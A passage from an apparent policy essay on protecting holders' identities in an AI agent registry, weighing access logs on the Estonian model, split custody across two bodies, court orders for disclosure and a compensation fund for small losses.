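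Estonia lets citizens see who has looked at their data and when. In an agent registry, the woman could find out that a court had opened her record on 3 July, and she could complain if a curious employee had opened it on 4 July. With split custody, each body could keep its own log, and an entry in one log with no match in the other would be a warning sign. But a log reveals misuse only afterwards, and only if someone reads it. A thief who copies the whole database may leave no entry. Estonia's system also doesn't hide which citizen is acting, so its logs make it easier to supervise identification but don't reduce how often it happens.

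Requiring a court order keeps out most people who want a name for bad reasons. Suppose a registry's staff decide requests themselves, and 1% of the 10,000 they get each year come from stalkers or other abusers. If the staff spot 90% of those, ten people are still exposed every year. A judge who hears from both sides should make fewer mistakes, but many victims can't afford to go to court over a small loss. A court order may also offer no protection to a journalist whose own government wants her name, because the court may not be trustworthy. She would be safer if half of the information linking her to her agent were held in a country whose courts would refuse the request.

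The route could depend on the size of the harm. For small losses, a compulsory fund could pay the victim while the name stayed sealed. For serious harm, or repeated claims against the same pseudonym, a court could order both bodies to release their halves, after giving the holder a chance to object through the registry. The stranger would get his 300 euros back without learning the woman's name, which would be released only if she kept selling tables that didn't exist.
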